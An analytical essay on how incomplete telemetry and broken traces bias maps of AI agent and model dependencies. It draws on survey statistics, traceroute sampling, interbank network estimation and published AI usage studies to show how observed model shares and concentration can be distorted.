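There is little evidence of adoption. According to the proposal, MCP's C# SDK and other implementations already used these names, and two outside projects, Logfire and ToolHive, could follow the same convention. This shows that working code exists, but not how many firms run it or how often a trace ID reaches another organization.

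If the booking firm followed Splunk's advice and deleted `traceparent` headers at its firewall, the copy of the trace context in `_meta` would still get through, because it is part of the message's content. The tool server might then continue the company's trace. That would improve the map, but the firm would lose the protection it thought it had. To restart traces reliably, it would need to apply the same rule in the MCP server. A related proposal, SEP-2028, deals with copying values from `_meta` into HTTP headers, which would let gateways and other web infrastructure read them without opening the message.

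Other agent protocols are in a similar position. SEP-414 points to an equivalent change in the documentation of the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another, runs over HTTP, so its requests can carry the `traceparent` header without a special field. With either protocol, the two firms' tracing tools have to send and accept `traceparent`, and the same advice about outside services applies.

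A trace can also break when an agent works for a long time before replying. Suppose the booking agent accepts the request at noon, negotiates with hotels for two hours, and then contacts the company with the result. The second contact is a new request in the opposite direction. If the booking agent's software saved the original trace ID, it could include that ID in the new request or add a link to the original trace. OpenTelemetry recommends links for long-running work started by a quick request. If the software didn't save the ID, the company's data will contain a call to `book_trip` that ended within a second and, two hours later, an unexplained request from an outside agent. A mapmaker who treated the two requests as unrelated would draw two edges, one in each direction, and might conclude that the booking firm depends on the company.

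## How do the gaps distort a dependency map?

An incomplete dependency map shows a larger share of the calls to some suppliers than to others, because some calls are more likely to reach the mapmaker's data. A call to a hosted model can leave one record with the customer and another with the provider, while a call to a self-hosted model leaves one at most. If every call had the same chance of reaching the data, the map would still have roughly the right proportions.

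### Who gains and who loses

Let *w*<sub>i</sub> be supplier *i*'s share of all model calls, and let *c*<sub>i</sub> be the coverage of those calls. The supplier's share of the recorded calls is then

*s*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>i</sub>*c*<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub>*c*<sub>j</sub>.

The denominator is the average coverage across suppliers, weighted by traffic. A supplier's share on the map equals its true share times *c*<sub>i</sub>, divided by this average, so the map overstates a supplier's share exactly when that supplier's coverage is above the average.

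Take an invented market with two hosted providers and one family of self-hosted models:

| | True share | Coverage | Recorded, per 1,000 calls | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted provider A | 50% | 0.8 | 400 | 78% |
| Hosted provider B | 20% | 0.5 | 100 | 19% |
| Self-hosted family C | 30% | 0.05 | 15 | 3% |

Half of B's calls are missing, yet its share is almost right because its coverage is close to the average of 0.515. A's share gains 28 percentage points, nearly all of them from C.

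The market also looks more concentrated than it is. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares. It equals 1 for a monopoly and 1/*n* for *n* suppliers of equal size. Here the true index is 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.38, about the same as for 2.6 equal suppliers. The observed index is 0.64, about the same as for 1.6 equal suppliers.

It would be easy to conclude that missing telemetry always makes a market look more concentrated. But suppose the self-hosted family is the largest supplier:

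| | True share | Coverage | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted provider A | 15% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Hosted provider B | 15% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Self-hosted family C | 70% | 0.05 | 13% |

The true concentration index is 0.535 and the observed index is 0.40, so the market now looks less concentrated than it is. The map still overstates the visible providers' shares, but now because it understates the share of C, the dominant supplier. C appears to be the smallest of the three, and it would need 16 times as many calls as A to look equally large.

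With these coverages and two equal hosted providers, the map overstates concentration when C has less than about 59% of all calls and understates it when C has more.

In the second market, A and B have the same coverage, so the map still correctly shows them as equal, no matter how many of C's calls are missing.

### When coverage is zero

If the mapmaker knew every supplier's coverage, they could divide each count by it to recover the true shares on average, as with known sampling rates. This fails for suppliers with zero coverage, because they have no count to divide.

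Suppose none of C's calls appear in the data. The map then shows A and B with 50% each and an index of 0.5, whether C's true share is 1% or 90%. Even an outside estimate of C's share wouldn't settle how concentrated the market is. If self-hosted models receive a share *h* of all calls and the hosted providers are equal, the true index lies between

0.5(1 − *h*)² and 0.5(1 − *h*)² + *h*².

The lower value applies if self-hosted use is split among very many small families, and the upper value applies if it all goes to one. At *h* = 70%, the range runs from 0.045 to 0.535, which covers nearly everything from a fragmented market to one with a dominant supplier. The scan of exposed Ollama servers suggests that a few families are common, but it provides little evidence about private deployments.

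The index also depends on what counts as a supplier. If a thousand firms of equal size run C on their own machines, the market is highly concentrated by model family (0.535) but hardly concentrated by operator (about 0.05). The model-family index is useful for assessing the risk of a flaw in C's weights, while the operator index is useful for assessing the risk that one company could raise prices or have an outage.

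### Why doesn't more data help?

Suppose a million calls take place in the first market and 515,000 of them leave a record. A's true share is 50%, but a mapmaker who obtains a random 1% of the records will estimate it at about 78%, with a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points. Adding the other 99% narrows the margin to 0.1 points but leaves the estimate at about 78%, so the mapmaker becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

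This happened to two large surveys during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first vaccine dose. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated the figure by 17 percentage points in May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos panel with only about 1,000 responses per wave was about 4 points off in mid-May, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

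Bradley and colleagues use a formula that splits the error of an average into three parts:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*.

*N* is the population size, *n* is the number of recorded cases, and *σ* is the quantity's standard deviation across the population. *ρ* is the correlation between a case's value and whether it was recorded. In the first market, a call counts as 1 if it goes to A and 0 otherwise. Then *σ* is 0.5, the square root is 0.97, and *ρ* is 0.57, so the error is 0.28, the same 28 points as before.

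In a random sample, *ρ* is close to zero. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) puts it on the order of 1/√*N*, or about 0.001 for a million calls. Nothing keeps *ρ* that small in telemetry, because calls to A are much more likely than calls to C to leave a record.

The formula also gives an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen cases that would produce an equally accurate estimate. This was below 10 for the Facebook survey in April 2021 and is about 3 for the 515,000 recorded calls. A few dozen calls, if they could be picked at random from the whole market, would produce a much more accurate estimate than all 515,000 recorded calls.

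The reported margin of error becomes more misleading as the data grows. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), about a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, shows that the error, measured in reported standard errors, grows with √*n* if the sampled fraction and *ρ* stay the same.

More data helps if it comes from the poorly covered part of the market. Raising C's coverage from 0.05 to 0.25 would lower A's observed share from 78% to 70%. Raising A's own coverage from 0.8 to 1 would instead increase that share to 81%. Perfect logs from the best-covered provider, which are likely to be the easiest to get, would therefore make the shares less accurate.

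A biased map may still be good for comparisons. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccine study, argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that *ρ* doesn't help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. It puts the Facebook survey's effective sample size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week when the survey is used to decide where to send resources.

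The vaccine data only partly supports that point, though it is reasonable in principle. The Facebook survey's ranking of states correlated with the official ranking at 0.31 in March 2021 and 0.78 by May. The survey's national error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the rise in vaccination.

Changes in coverage would distort trends in a dependency map in the same way. If a popular model server began to report usage by default and C's coverage in the second market rose from 0.05 to 0.10, C's observed share would rise from 13% to 23% even if no firm changed its model.

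### What a missing link does to the trip to Oslo

A missing link can also make the structure of a dependency map wrong, even if all the shares are right. In the Oslo trip, the travel agent depends on the open-weight model through a chain that includes the booking tool and the booking agent.

If the trace breaks at `book_trip` and the mapmaker has both firms' databases but can't tell that they refer to the same tool, the chain splits in two. The tool appears at the end of the company's piece and again at the start of the booking firm's. If the booking firm records nothing, only the company's piece is left.

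The distortion shows up in two measures, betweenness and a simple cascade test. Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others, so a high value marks an intermediary. The cascade test removes one node and then stops every node that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

| | True graph | Broken trace | Booking firm unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pieces | 1 | 2 | 1 |
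| Longest chain of calls | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Betweenness of the booking tool | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Betweenness of the booking agent | 2 | 1 | not on the map |
| Nodes that stop if the open-weight model fails | 3 | 2 | model not on the map |

With the trace broken, the map no longer shows that the company's travel agent depends on the open-weight model. All the calls are still recorded, so someone who checked only the totals would not notice the missing dependency.

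Breaks of this sort are common even inside one company. In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 673 of 1,133 services at a large video platform as losing a request's context in at least one place. The later call then looked like the start of a new request, and a real dependency disappeared from the graph. Of 123 sampled broken calls, 91% were in services with at least five layers of other services above them. If agents' traces break in similar places, they would tend to lose the far end of the chain, where a shared model is likely to be.

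Attaching every orphaned call to the nearest plausible parent won't repair such a graph. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls that seemed to have no parent and found that only 15.6% had really lost their context. Over half were work that no user request had caused or that developers had detached on purpose. The count of 673 services was also based on calls that seemed to have no parent, so it may include some false alarms. The team replayed traffic and read the source code to tell the cases apart. Their repairs cut the platform's break rate from 20% to 9% in 112 days, but nobody could do the same across hundreds of unrelated firms.

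### The shared model that nobody drew

Unrecorded operators distort a dependency map most when they share a supplier. Suppose 100 companies each use a main booking firm and a backup, chosen at random from the same ten firms. Eight of the ten run the same family of open-weight models, and none of the ten shares telemetry.

On the resulting map, every company seems well protected because no single failure can stop both of its booking firms. If a flaw then forces everyone to stop using the model family, eight of the ten booking firms stop, and a company can't book if both of its firms are among them. The chance of that is (8/10) × (7/9), or 62%, so about 62 of the 100 companies lose the service, compared with none predicted from the map.

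It would also mislead anyone calculating the risk. If each booking firm has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, a planner who assumed the failures were independent would multiply the two chances and expect both firms to fail together once in 10,000 months. If the firms fail only when the model they share does, they fail together once in 100 months.

In the true graph, eight firms depend on the model family, but it is missing from the map. Even complete telemetry might not fix this. If each firm had fine-tuned the model and renamed it, the map would show eight models with one user each.

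Missing links can also make a cascade look worse than it would be. If sampling discards every call to a company's rarely used backup firm, the map will show the main firm as a single point of failure. Omitting a substitute like this overstates the damage, while omitting something an agent needs understates it.

### Hubs that weren't there

Researchers who mapped the internet around 2000 had a similar problem, and their mistakes are well documented. They used traceroute, which lists the routers on the path from one computer to another. A typical study traced paths from a few computers to many destinations and merged the paths into a map. Several of these maps suggested that the number of links per router followed a power law, in which most routers have few links and a small number have very many.

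Lakhina, Byers and colleagues tested the method on networks they had generated in *Sampling Biases in IP Topology Measurements* (2002). One had 100,000 nodes with an average of 15 links each, placed at random, so it had no real hubs. They picked 1, 5 or 10 sources and 1,000 destinations, found the shortest path from each source to each destination, and kept only the links on those paths. The resulting map had a long tail of seemingly well-connected nodes, and its distribution of links per node could be mistaken for a power law.

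The nodes on the map had about as many true links as other nodes, but the method missed most of those links. It found most of a node's links only at the source and one step away, and even there it needed many destinations. Lakhina and colleagues call the visibility of links beyond that "abysmal".

Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues later proved in *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling* that the effect is general. Mapping from a single source produces an apparent power law even in a random network where every node has the same number of links. *Why Mapping the Internet is Hard* shows that even when a network does follow a power law, the map's accuracy depends heavily on the number of poorly connected nodes.

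By then the original finding had already changed how researchers simulated networks and contributed to an "avalanche" of new models that produce power laws, according to *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007).

Lakhina and colleagues proposed two checks for bias that could also be applied to a map of agents. The first is whether the nodes with the most links are close to the sources, and the second is whether the distribution of links per node changes with distance from the sources. Neither should be true of an unbiased map. Of three real internet datasets, two failed both checks and the third was inconclusive. For agents, the sources would be the firms that contributed telemetry, and distance would be the number of calls from the nearest such firm.

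The hubs could be real even if the checks fail. For example, a large model provider that shares its logs is a source of the data and very probably a real hub too.

The comparison with agents is also imperfect, and most of the differences make the agents' map worse. Routers that belong to other organizations usually answer a traceroute probe, so researchers can map some of what lies past the first boundary, but the company's trace of the Oslo trip normally stops at `book_trip`. Internet researchers could also add destinations at will, while someone mapping agents has to wait for real calls. And traceroute missed links because of where they were, whereas firms choose whether to record their agents, so the links missing from the agents' map may differ from the recorded ones in many ways.

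### When 70% is enough, and when it isn't

Sociologists have long had to work with incomplete networks, because some people don't answer questionnaires. In *Effects of missing data in social networks*, Kossinets measured the consequences using a network of 16,726 physicists and their 22,016 papers. Two physicists counted as connected if they had written a paper together. Kossinets treated the data as complete, removed parts of it at random, and compared the results with the original.

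| What is missing | Average number of links | Clustering (how often two contacts of the same person are connected) |
|---|---|---|
| Some people | Falls | Hardly changes |
| Some papers | Falls, but more slowly | Rises |
| Answers from some people | Falls least | Falls |

Two kinds of missing data can therefore push the same measure in opposite directions. Kossinets notes that the two errors might cancel out by chance, in which case fixing only one would make the estimate worse.

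The most encouraging result is that when at least 70% of people responded, the error in the average number of links stayed below 10%. Someone mapping dependencies between firms might hope for similar accuracy with telemetry from 70% of them.

A dependency map that includes self-hosted models would probably lose more of its links to non-reporting than the social network in Kossinets's simulation did. In the simulation, either person could report a link, so it disappeared only if neither answered. If 30% of people don't answer, that happens to about 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of links. A call to a hosted model works the same way, since the customer and the provider can each report it. Only the operator can report a call to a self-hosted model, so if 30% of operators don't report, 30% of those links are lost. Kossinets also chose the non-respondents at random, while firms that opt out of telemetry probably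 differ from the rest.

For agents, the closest match to a missing paper is a missing model family, because a family connects all the firms that run it, as a paper connects all its authors. The eight booking firms share a model, so leaving out its family removes all 28 links between them. *Missing data in multiplex networks* (2014) gives an everyday version, in which two employees seem unconnected within their department but both work with the same person in another.

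### How bank regulators fill in the blanks

Banks lend to each other, and if one fails, its lenders may fail too. In many countries, regulators know how much each bank lends and borrows in total but not which banks it deals with, so they have to guess the links.

Suppose two firms make 100 calls each, and two model families receive 100 calls each. A method called maximum entropy spreads the calls as evenly as the totals allow, so each firm sends 50 calls to each family. Another method, minimum density, uses as few links as possible, so each firm sends all 100 calls to a different family. Both results fit the totals equally well. If one family then fails, the first method predicts that both firms lose half their calls, while the second predicts that one firm loses all of its calls. If a firm can survive losing half its calls but no more, the first method predicts that no firm fails and the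 second predicts that one does.

Anand, Craig and von Peter (2014), in *Filling in the Blanks*, proposed the minimum-density method and tested both against the actual loans among 1,779 German banks in 2003:

| | True network | Maximum entropy | Minimum density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links in use | 0.59% | 92.8% | 0.11% |
| Average number of partners, as lender or as borrower | 10.5 | 1,649 | 1.9 |
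| How often two partners of a bank are linked | 33% | 99.8% | 0.03% |

They then simulated the failure of each bank in turn, with every bank's capital slightly reduced. Most failures in the true network caused no others, but the worst one brought down more than 1,200 banks. Maximum entropy understated the damage because it gave every bank so many partners that no single loss was large. Minimum density almost always overstated it. Anand and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods to get a range that probably contains the true damage.

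An earlier study of Italian banks reached a similar result. *Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market* (Mistrulli, 2011) compared the actual loans among all Italian banks with maximum-entropy estimates. According to *Assessing systemic risk due to fire sales spillover* (2015), the true network was very sparse, but the estimate connected every bank to every other and understated contagion.

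According to *Systemic risk in interbank networks* (2021), better methods give decent estimates of risk for the system as a whole, but these estimates differed significantly from the observed risk in turbulent periods such as the one after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Individual banks were also typically more or less risky than their balance sheets implied. Both weaknesses would matter for agent dependency maps, since people would consult them mainly during outages and a firm would want to know about its own suppliers.

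The size of a loan shows roughly how much the lender could lose, but the number of calls to a tool doesn't show how much an agent depends on it. A shared model family is more like an asset that many banks own than like a loan. The 2015 paper on fire sales studies that case, in which one bank's forced selling lowers the price for all the others. It estimates the risk from the size of each bank and the total value of each asset, without knowing which bank holds what.

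The equivalent for agents would be the number of calls each firm makes and the total use of each model family. Providers of hosted models could supply totals for their own services, but no such totals exist for self-hosted families. Neither method would have anything to distribute for those families, so the range between the two methods' results would cover only the hosted part of the market.

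## Do published studies of AI usage show the bias?

Published studies disagree about which models are used most, roughly as we would expect if each study covered some models better than others. But the studies also count different things, such as tokens, organizations and machines, and none of them measured the calls it missed.

### A hundred trillion tokens through one gateway

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed over 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 300 models, focusing on the 13 months to November 2025. Three of its five authors work at OpenRouter and two at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

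The data includes each request's time, model, hosting company and token count, and whether the model called a tool, but none of the text. It is unusually good on open-weight models because it identifies both the model and its host.

OpenRouter used a Google text classifier to sort about 0.25% of prompts and replies by type of use, and gave the researchers only the resulting categories. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or about 250 tokens. Programming prompts often exceed 20,000 tokens, so the classifier may categorize them from about 1% of their text. The sample comes only from users who agreed to share data in return for a discount, and they probably care more about price than other users. The finding that roleplay accounts for about half of open-weight tokens depends on this sample.

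The model figures don't have this problem because they come from the request records. Open-weight models reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025. DeepSeek led the open-weight developers with 14.4 trillion tokens, followed by Qwen with 5.6 trillion and Meta's Llama with 4.0 trillion.

These shares have since changed a lot. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz (2026), a venture capital investor, put open-weight models at 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week, counting only traffic that he could label as open or closed. He cautions that OpenRouter "is not the whole AI economy" and that open models are still a fraction of overall use. In July, Tunguz (2026) reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.2 handled 495 billion tokens a day, more than the leading closed models.

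In their introduction, Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter's traffic "a representative cross-section" of how people use models, but in their limitations section they describe it as a partial view that leaves out enterprise usage, locally hosted models and closed internal systems. The second description is much more accurate, because the users left out probably choose different models from the people who use a gateway.

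### Did most requests become agentic?

The OpenRouter records don't show which requests came from agents, so Aubakirova and colleagues relied on indirect signs of agent use. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, went from a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 to more than half. The share of tokens from requests ending in a tool call also rose, and the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000.

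They conclude that the median request is now part of an "agent-like loop", but these figures can't show that. If 80% of requests still had 1,500 tokens and the other 20% had 24,000, the average would be 6,000 and the median wouldn't have changed. Something like this may well have happened, since programming prompts caused most of the growth while the length of other prompts stayed fairly flat.

Tool calls are better evidence of agents, but a single customer can skew the count. In the version of the study on OpenRouter's website, Aubakirova and colleagues attribute most of a spike in tool calls in May 2025 to one large account. Someone mapping agent use who compared April with May would have seen what looked like an increase across the whole platform. The records also don't identify who runs each tool, so even an accurate count would add few edges beyond the model to a dependency map.

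### Did small models decline, or move to people's own machines?

Aubakirova and colleagues also divided open-weight models into small (fewer than 15 billion parameters), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large (70 billion or more). The small models' share of open-weight tokens fell during the year, and they suggest that small models may no longer dominate open-weight use.

Mozilla.ai, an AI company started by the Mozilla Foundation, objected in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* that OpenRouter's records miss local use of small models. These models are designed to run on ordinary computers, with programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama. When a firm moves a small model from a commercial host to its own machine, the firm's requests disappear from OpenRouter's records, just as they would if it had abandoned the model. Mozilla.ai has a commercial interest here, because the post promotes its product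 for tracking local use. The post gives no figures on how much local use there is, but the objection is sound without them.

Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge this bias in a paragraph that appears in a January 2026 paper version of their study but not in the website version. They write that small models are the ones people most often self-host, and that it is "entirely possible" that total use of small models grew while their share on OpenRouter fell. They ask readers to treat the result as a finding about the platform. The paragraph doesn't mention Mozilla.ai, so it may not be a reply to that post.

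Small-model use could have grown even on OpenRouter, because the study reports small models' share of a rising total. If their share halved while open-weight traffic tripled, small-model tokens would have risen by 50%.

It is harder to argue that small models kept their share of all open-weight use, including local use. Suppose open-weight traffic on the gateway grows from 100 units to 500, and small-model traffic grows from 40 units to 100. The small models' share of gateway traffic falls from 40% to 20%. Suppose also that people run only small models on their own machines, and that this local use starts at 40 units. Small models would then start with 57% of all open-weight use. For them to keep that share, local use would have to reach 433 units, nearly 11 times its starting level. That could happen, but it would take much more than a few firms moving their models in-house.

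The scans of exposed Ollama servers can't answer this question either. Most of the models running in Censys' snapshot were small, but a one-day snapshot can't show whether such use is growing.

The study shows that small models lost share on OpenRouter but doesn't establish why. It already tracks whether users return to a model from month to month, so OpenRouter could narrow down the answer by following the accounts that used small models in early 2025 and later cut back. If most of them sent more work to larger models instead, switching probably explains the decline. If many of them left OpenRouter, some may have begun to self-host, though others may have found another commercial host or ended their projects.

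### What a model provider can see

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's own records, which are much more detailed than OpenRouter's but cover only Claude models. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and studies agents in two datasets.

One data set is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public programming interface (API), which thousands of customers use to build their own agents. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same agent session, so it analyzed each call separately. The other comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

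The API data is broad but does not include sessions. The Claude Code data does include them, but it comes from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. A later Anthropic study has the same limitation, since it covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

If the travel agent in the Oslo trip ran on Claude, the API sample could include its call to `book_trip`. Anthropic uses Claude to classify each tool call based on the surrounding conversation, so Anthropic could probably tell that the call was about travel. It couldn't reliably connect that call to the rest of the agent's work, and it would have no record of the booking agent or the open-weight model.

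Anthropic often can't tell whether an action Claude took was real. It doesn't know whether the financial trades Claude orders go through, and it believes many apparent data thefts are security tests. On a dependency map, these test calls could look like real business relationships.

Software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of the tool calls in the API sample. Anthropic points out that sampling individual calls gives extra weight to agents that make many of them, such as coding agents that edit files repeatedly. If a coding task took 20 tool calls and any other task took four, software engineering would account for half of the calls but only a sixth of the tasks. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is a claim about all agents, which goes well beyond data on one provider's tool calls.

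The study also omits groups of actions that too few customers perform, presumably to protect their privacy. A specialized tool that only a few firms use could therefore be missing from the published results even if every call to it was in Anthropic's logs.

### What an observability vendor can see

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on traces of model calls from more than a thousand organizations, which use many different model providers. The share using OpenAI fell from 75% to 63% in a year, while the share using Google's Gemini rose by 20 percentage points and the share using Anthropic's Claude by 23. These changes don't cancel out because an organization can use several providers, and more than 70% use at least three models.

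Datadog notes that OpenAI didn't lose customers, since the number of organizations using it more than doubled. For that number to double while OpenAI's share fell from 75% to 63%, the total number of organizations in the data must have grown at least 2.4-fold, so at least 58% of those in the newer data were not in the older data. OpenAI's share could have fallen because these newcomers chose other providers more often, even if no established customer reduced its use of OpenAI.

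The study provides very little information on self-hosting. Datadog combines all providers except OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into "Other", so it has no separate figure for self-hosted models or for any open-weight family. Some self-hosted calls may be labeled `openai` and counted as OpenAI's, and Datadog doesn't say whether it checked for this. It acknowledges that its customers use cloud services more than firms in general, which probably means they self-host less.

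Broken traces may also affect Datadog's findings about how agents are built. Datadog found that 59% of requests to agentic applications involved only one service call, and concluded that most agents are still "monolithic", with everything in one program. But a request that passes through several organizations can look just as simple if the trace stops at the first organization, as it does in the company's records of the Oslo trip.

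Reports of such studies can easily obscure who was counted. Knowles (2026) opens *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* by stating that 69% of companies run three or more models, and explains only later that the data come from Datadog's customers.

### Comparing the rankings

| Vantage point | Who is counted | Unit | Who is missing | What leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, 2024–2025 (Aubakirova and colleagues) | OpenRouter users | Tokens | Firms that buy directly from providers or self-host | Closed models overall; DeepSeek among open-weight developers |
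| Gateway, June 2026 (Tunguz) | OpenRouter users in one week | Tokens | The same firms | Open-weight models (69%) |
| Model provider (Anthropic) | Anthropic's API customers and Claude Code users | Tool calls; stretches of work | Users of other developers' models | No ranking, since all the models are Anthropic's |
| Observability vendor (Datadog) | Customers that trace their model calls | Organizations | Firms without tracing or with another vendor | OpenAI (63%) |
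| Internet scan (SentinelLABS) | Exposed Ollama servers | Hosts | Private servers, other model servers and closed models | Llama |

Some of these rankings would differ even if every study had complete data. Take an invented market of ten firms, each of which uses one model:

| Model | Firms | Tokens per firm | Price per million tokens | Share of firms | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
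| X | 7 | 1 million | $1.00 | 70% | 7% | 8% |
| Y | 2 | 10 million | $2.50 | 20% | 20% | 58% |
| Z | 1 | 73 million | $0.40 | 10% | 73% | 34% |

In published studies, which provider leads can depend on whether the study measures firms, spending or tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Anthropic received over 60% of spending on programming for most of the period they studied, while OpenAI's share was about 8% in late 2025. Datadog found that 63% of its customers use OpenAI. Both findings can be true because Datadog's figure counts a firm as a user regardless of how many calls it makes.

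The two rankings of open-weight models are easier to compare, though OpenRouter's counts tokens and the one for exposed servers counts hosts. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 led on the exposed servers. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek came first and Google, which makes Gemma, came tenth with 0.8 trillion tokens. Coverage bias would produce this difference if people rent access to the largest models, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which are far too large for most home computers, and run smaller ones themselves.

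The scan's method could also explain part of the difference, because it counts installed models and may attribute some of DeepSeek's small models to Qwen or Llama.

The two datasets probably differ in geography too. About 5% of OpenRouter's tokens were in simplified Chinese, while about 30% of the exposed servers were in China. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Chinese developers may write many of their prompts in English, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the datasets cover quite different groups of people.

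### Which way is the gateway wrong?

It would be natural to assume that OpenRouter understates open-weight models because it misses self-hosted ones. But it also misses large firms that buy closed models directly from their developers. These two gaps push the open-weight share in opposite directions. By the observed-share formula, either could have the larger effect:

| | Share of all tokens | OpenRouter's coverage | Recorded, per million tokens |
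|---|---|---|---|
| **Market 1** | | | |
| Closed models | 80% | 0.5% | 4,000 |
| Open-weight models on commercial hosts | 10% | 8% | 8,000 |
| Self-hosted open-weight models | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| **Market 2** | | | |
| Closed models | 15% | 1% | 1,500 |
| Open-weight models on commercial hosts | 15% | 2% | 3,000 |
| Self-hosted open-weight models | 70% | 0 | 0 |

In both of these invented markets, open-weight models make up 67% of the recorded tokens, close to Tunguz's figure. Their true share is 20% in the first market and 85% in the second.

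The first market is probably closer to reality, since OpenRouter seems to attract people who shop around on price. In August, Tunguz (2026) reported that 84% of its tokens went to models below the state of the art. The six models with most of that traffic cost about 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. A bank with a contract for a closed model has less reason to use a service that mainly offers easy switching between models. This is only an inference about who the customers are, though, and nobody has measured OpenRouter's coverage.

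The rise from about a third to 69% in roughly six months is also ambiguous. OpenRouter's existing users may have switched to open-weight models, many new users who prefer cheap models may have joined, or large users of closed models may have left to buy directly. The snapshot may also have been taken at an unusual time, since Tunguz notes that token use surges after new releases. Only a switch by existing users would be good evidence that firms in general are changing what they depend on.

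The studies are therefore consistent with coverage bias, but they do not show how large it is. Differences in units, dates, labels and customers could also explain much of the disagreement between them, though the difference in customers is partly a coverage problem.

### What would a direct test need?

Researchers could measure the error in the Covid-19 surveys because they had official vaccination counts to compare them with. Nobody has an equivalent count of AI use, so a direct test would have to create one for a smaller group:

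1. Choose organizations at random from a business register instead of a vendor's customer list, and include enough large ones.
2. For one month, count all of their model calls, including calls to private servers, and record the tokens and cost of each.
3. Check which calls also appear in the records of the gateway, the model provider and the observability vendor.
4. Calculate the coverage of each model family in each set of records, and compare its recorded share with its true share.

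This would keep the organizations, the month and the unit the same, so any difference between the two shares would come from coverage.

Recruiting firms would be hard because they would have to let researchers count calls on their private servers, and those that refused might be the ones that self-host the most. An easier test could use firms that already log both hosted and local calls, for example with Mozilla.ai's product. Researchers would calculate each model's share with and without the local calls. These firms wouldn't represent the whole market, but the comparison would show how much leaving out local calls changes the models' ranking.

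## Which other sources can fill the gaps?

Nobody has yet recruited a random sample of firms willing to have all their model calls counted. Until someone does, mapmakers have to look for sources that don't rely on agents reporting their own activity. On the Oslo trip, each would show something different:

| Source | Company → hosted model | Company → booking firm | Booking agent → open-weight model |
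|---|---|---|---|
| Company's network log | Yes | Yes, as a web address | No |
| Operating-system monitor | Yes, if the company installs one | Yes, if the company installs one | Yes, if the booking firm installs one |
| Booking firm's tool log | No | Yes | No |
| Model downloads | No | No | A download, but no calls |
| Bill of materials | If the company lists it | If the company lists it | If the booking firm lists it |
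| Public documents | If somebody announced it | If somebody announced it | Rarely |
| Survey | If the respondent knows | If the respondent knows | Only if the booking firm takes part |

### Traffic leaving the company

Many companies route employees' web traffic through a proxy, a server that inspects each request before passing it on. The proxy's log of outgoing requests, or egress log, can show who sent a request, where it went and its User-Agent, a short text that a program uses to identify itself. An untraced agent still appears in this log when it calls a hosted model.

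Netskope, a security company that runs such a service, published figures from a subset of its customers for June 2025 to July 2026. In a year, the share of organizations using Claude Code rose from under 1% to 75%. Netskope also reported that 41% used Ollama, which is a more unusual measurement because Ollama's local calls never reach a proxy.

An earlier Netskope report explains how customers can find Ollama in their logs by searching for User-Agents that begin with `ollama`. The program contacts the internet for tasks such as downloading a model or using one of Ollama's cloud models. The logs therefore show that somebody has Ollama, but not how often they call a local model, and one engineer in a firm of 10,000 is enough for the firm to be counted. In May 2025, Netskope saw people downloading from Hugging Face in 67% of organizations, but on average only 0.3% of users did so. The 41% figure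 for Ollama may also reflect a small share of users, so it doesn't show that 41% of firms depend on self-hosted models.

Netskope also ranked the models that organizations use in Ollama. Gemma 4 was well ahead, followed by versions of Qwen and Llama. The same three families led in the internet scan of exposed Ollama servers, though in a different order. Because the two groups of users are quite different, this agreement makes it more likely that self-hosters get their models from the same few suppliers. But both rankings cover only Ollama.

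Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, describe four limits of network logs:

- They show a connection but not the program that opened it.
- They miss laptops outside the office network, unless the laptop runs the proxy's software.
- They miss local models.
- Newer encryption can hide the name of the server.

The log's usefulness also depends on the catalog used to read it. Microsoft's discovery service recognizes more than 31,000 applications but can't find one that isn't in its catalog.

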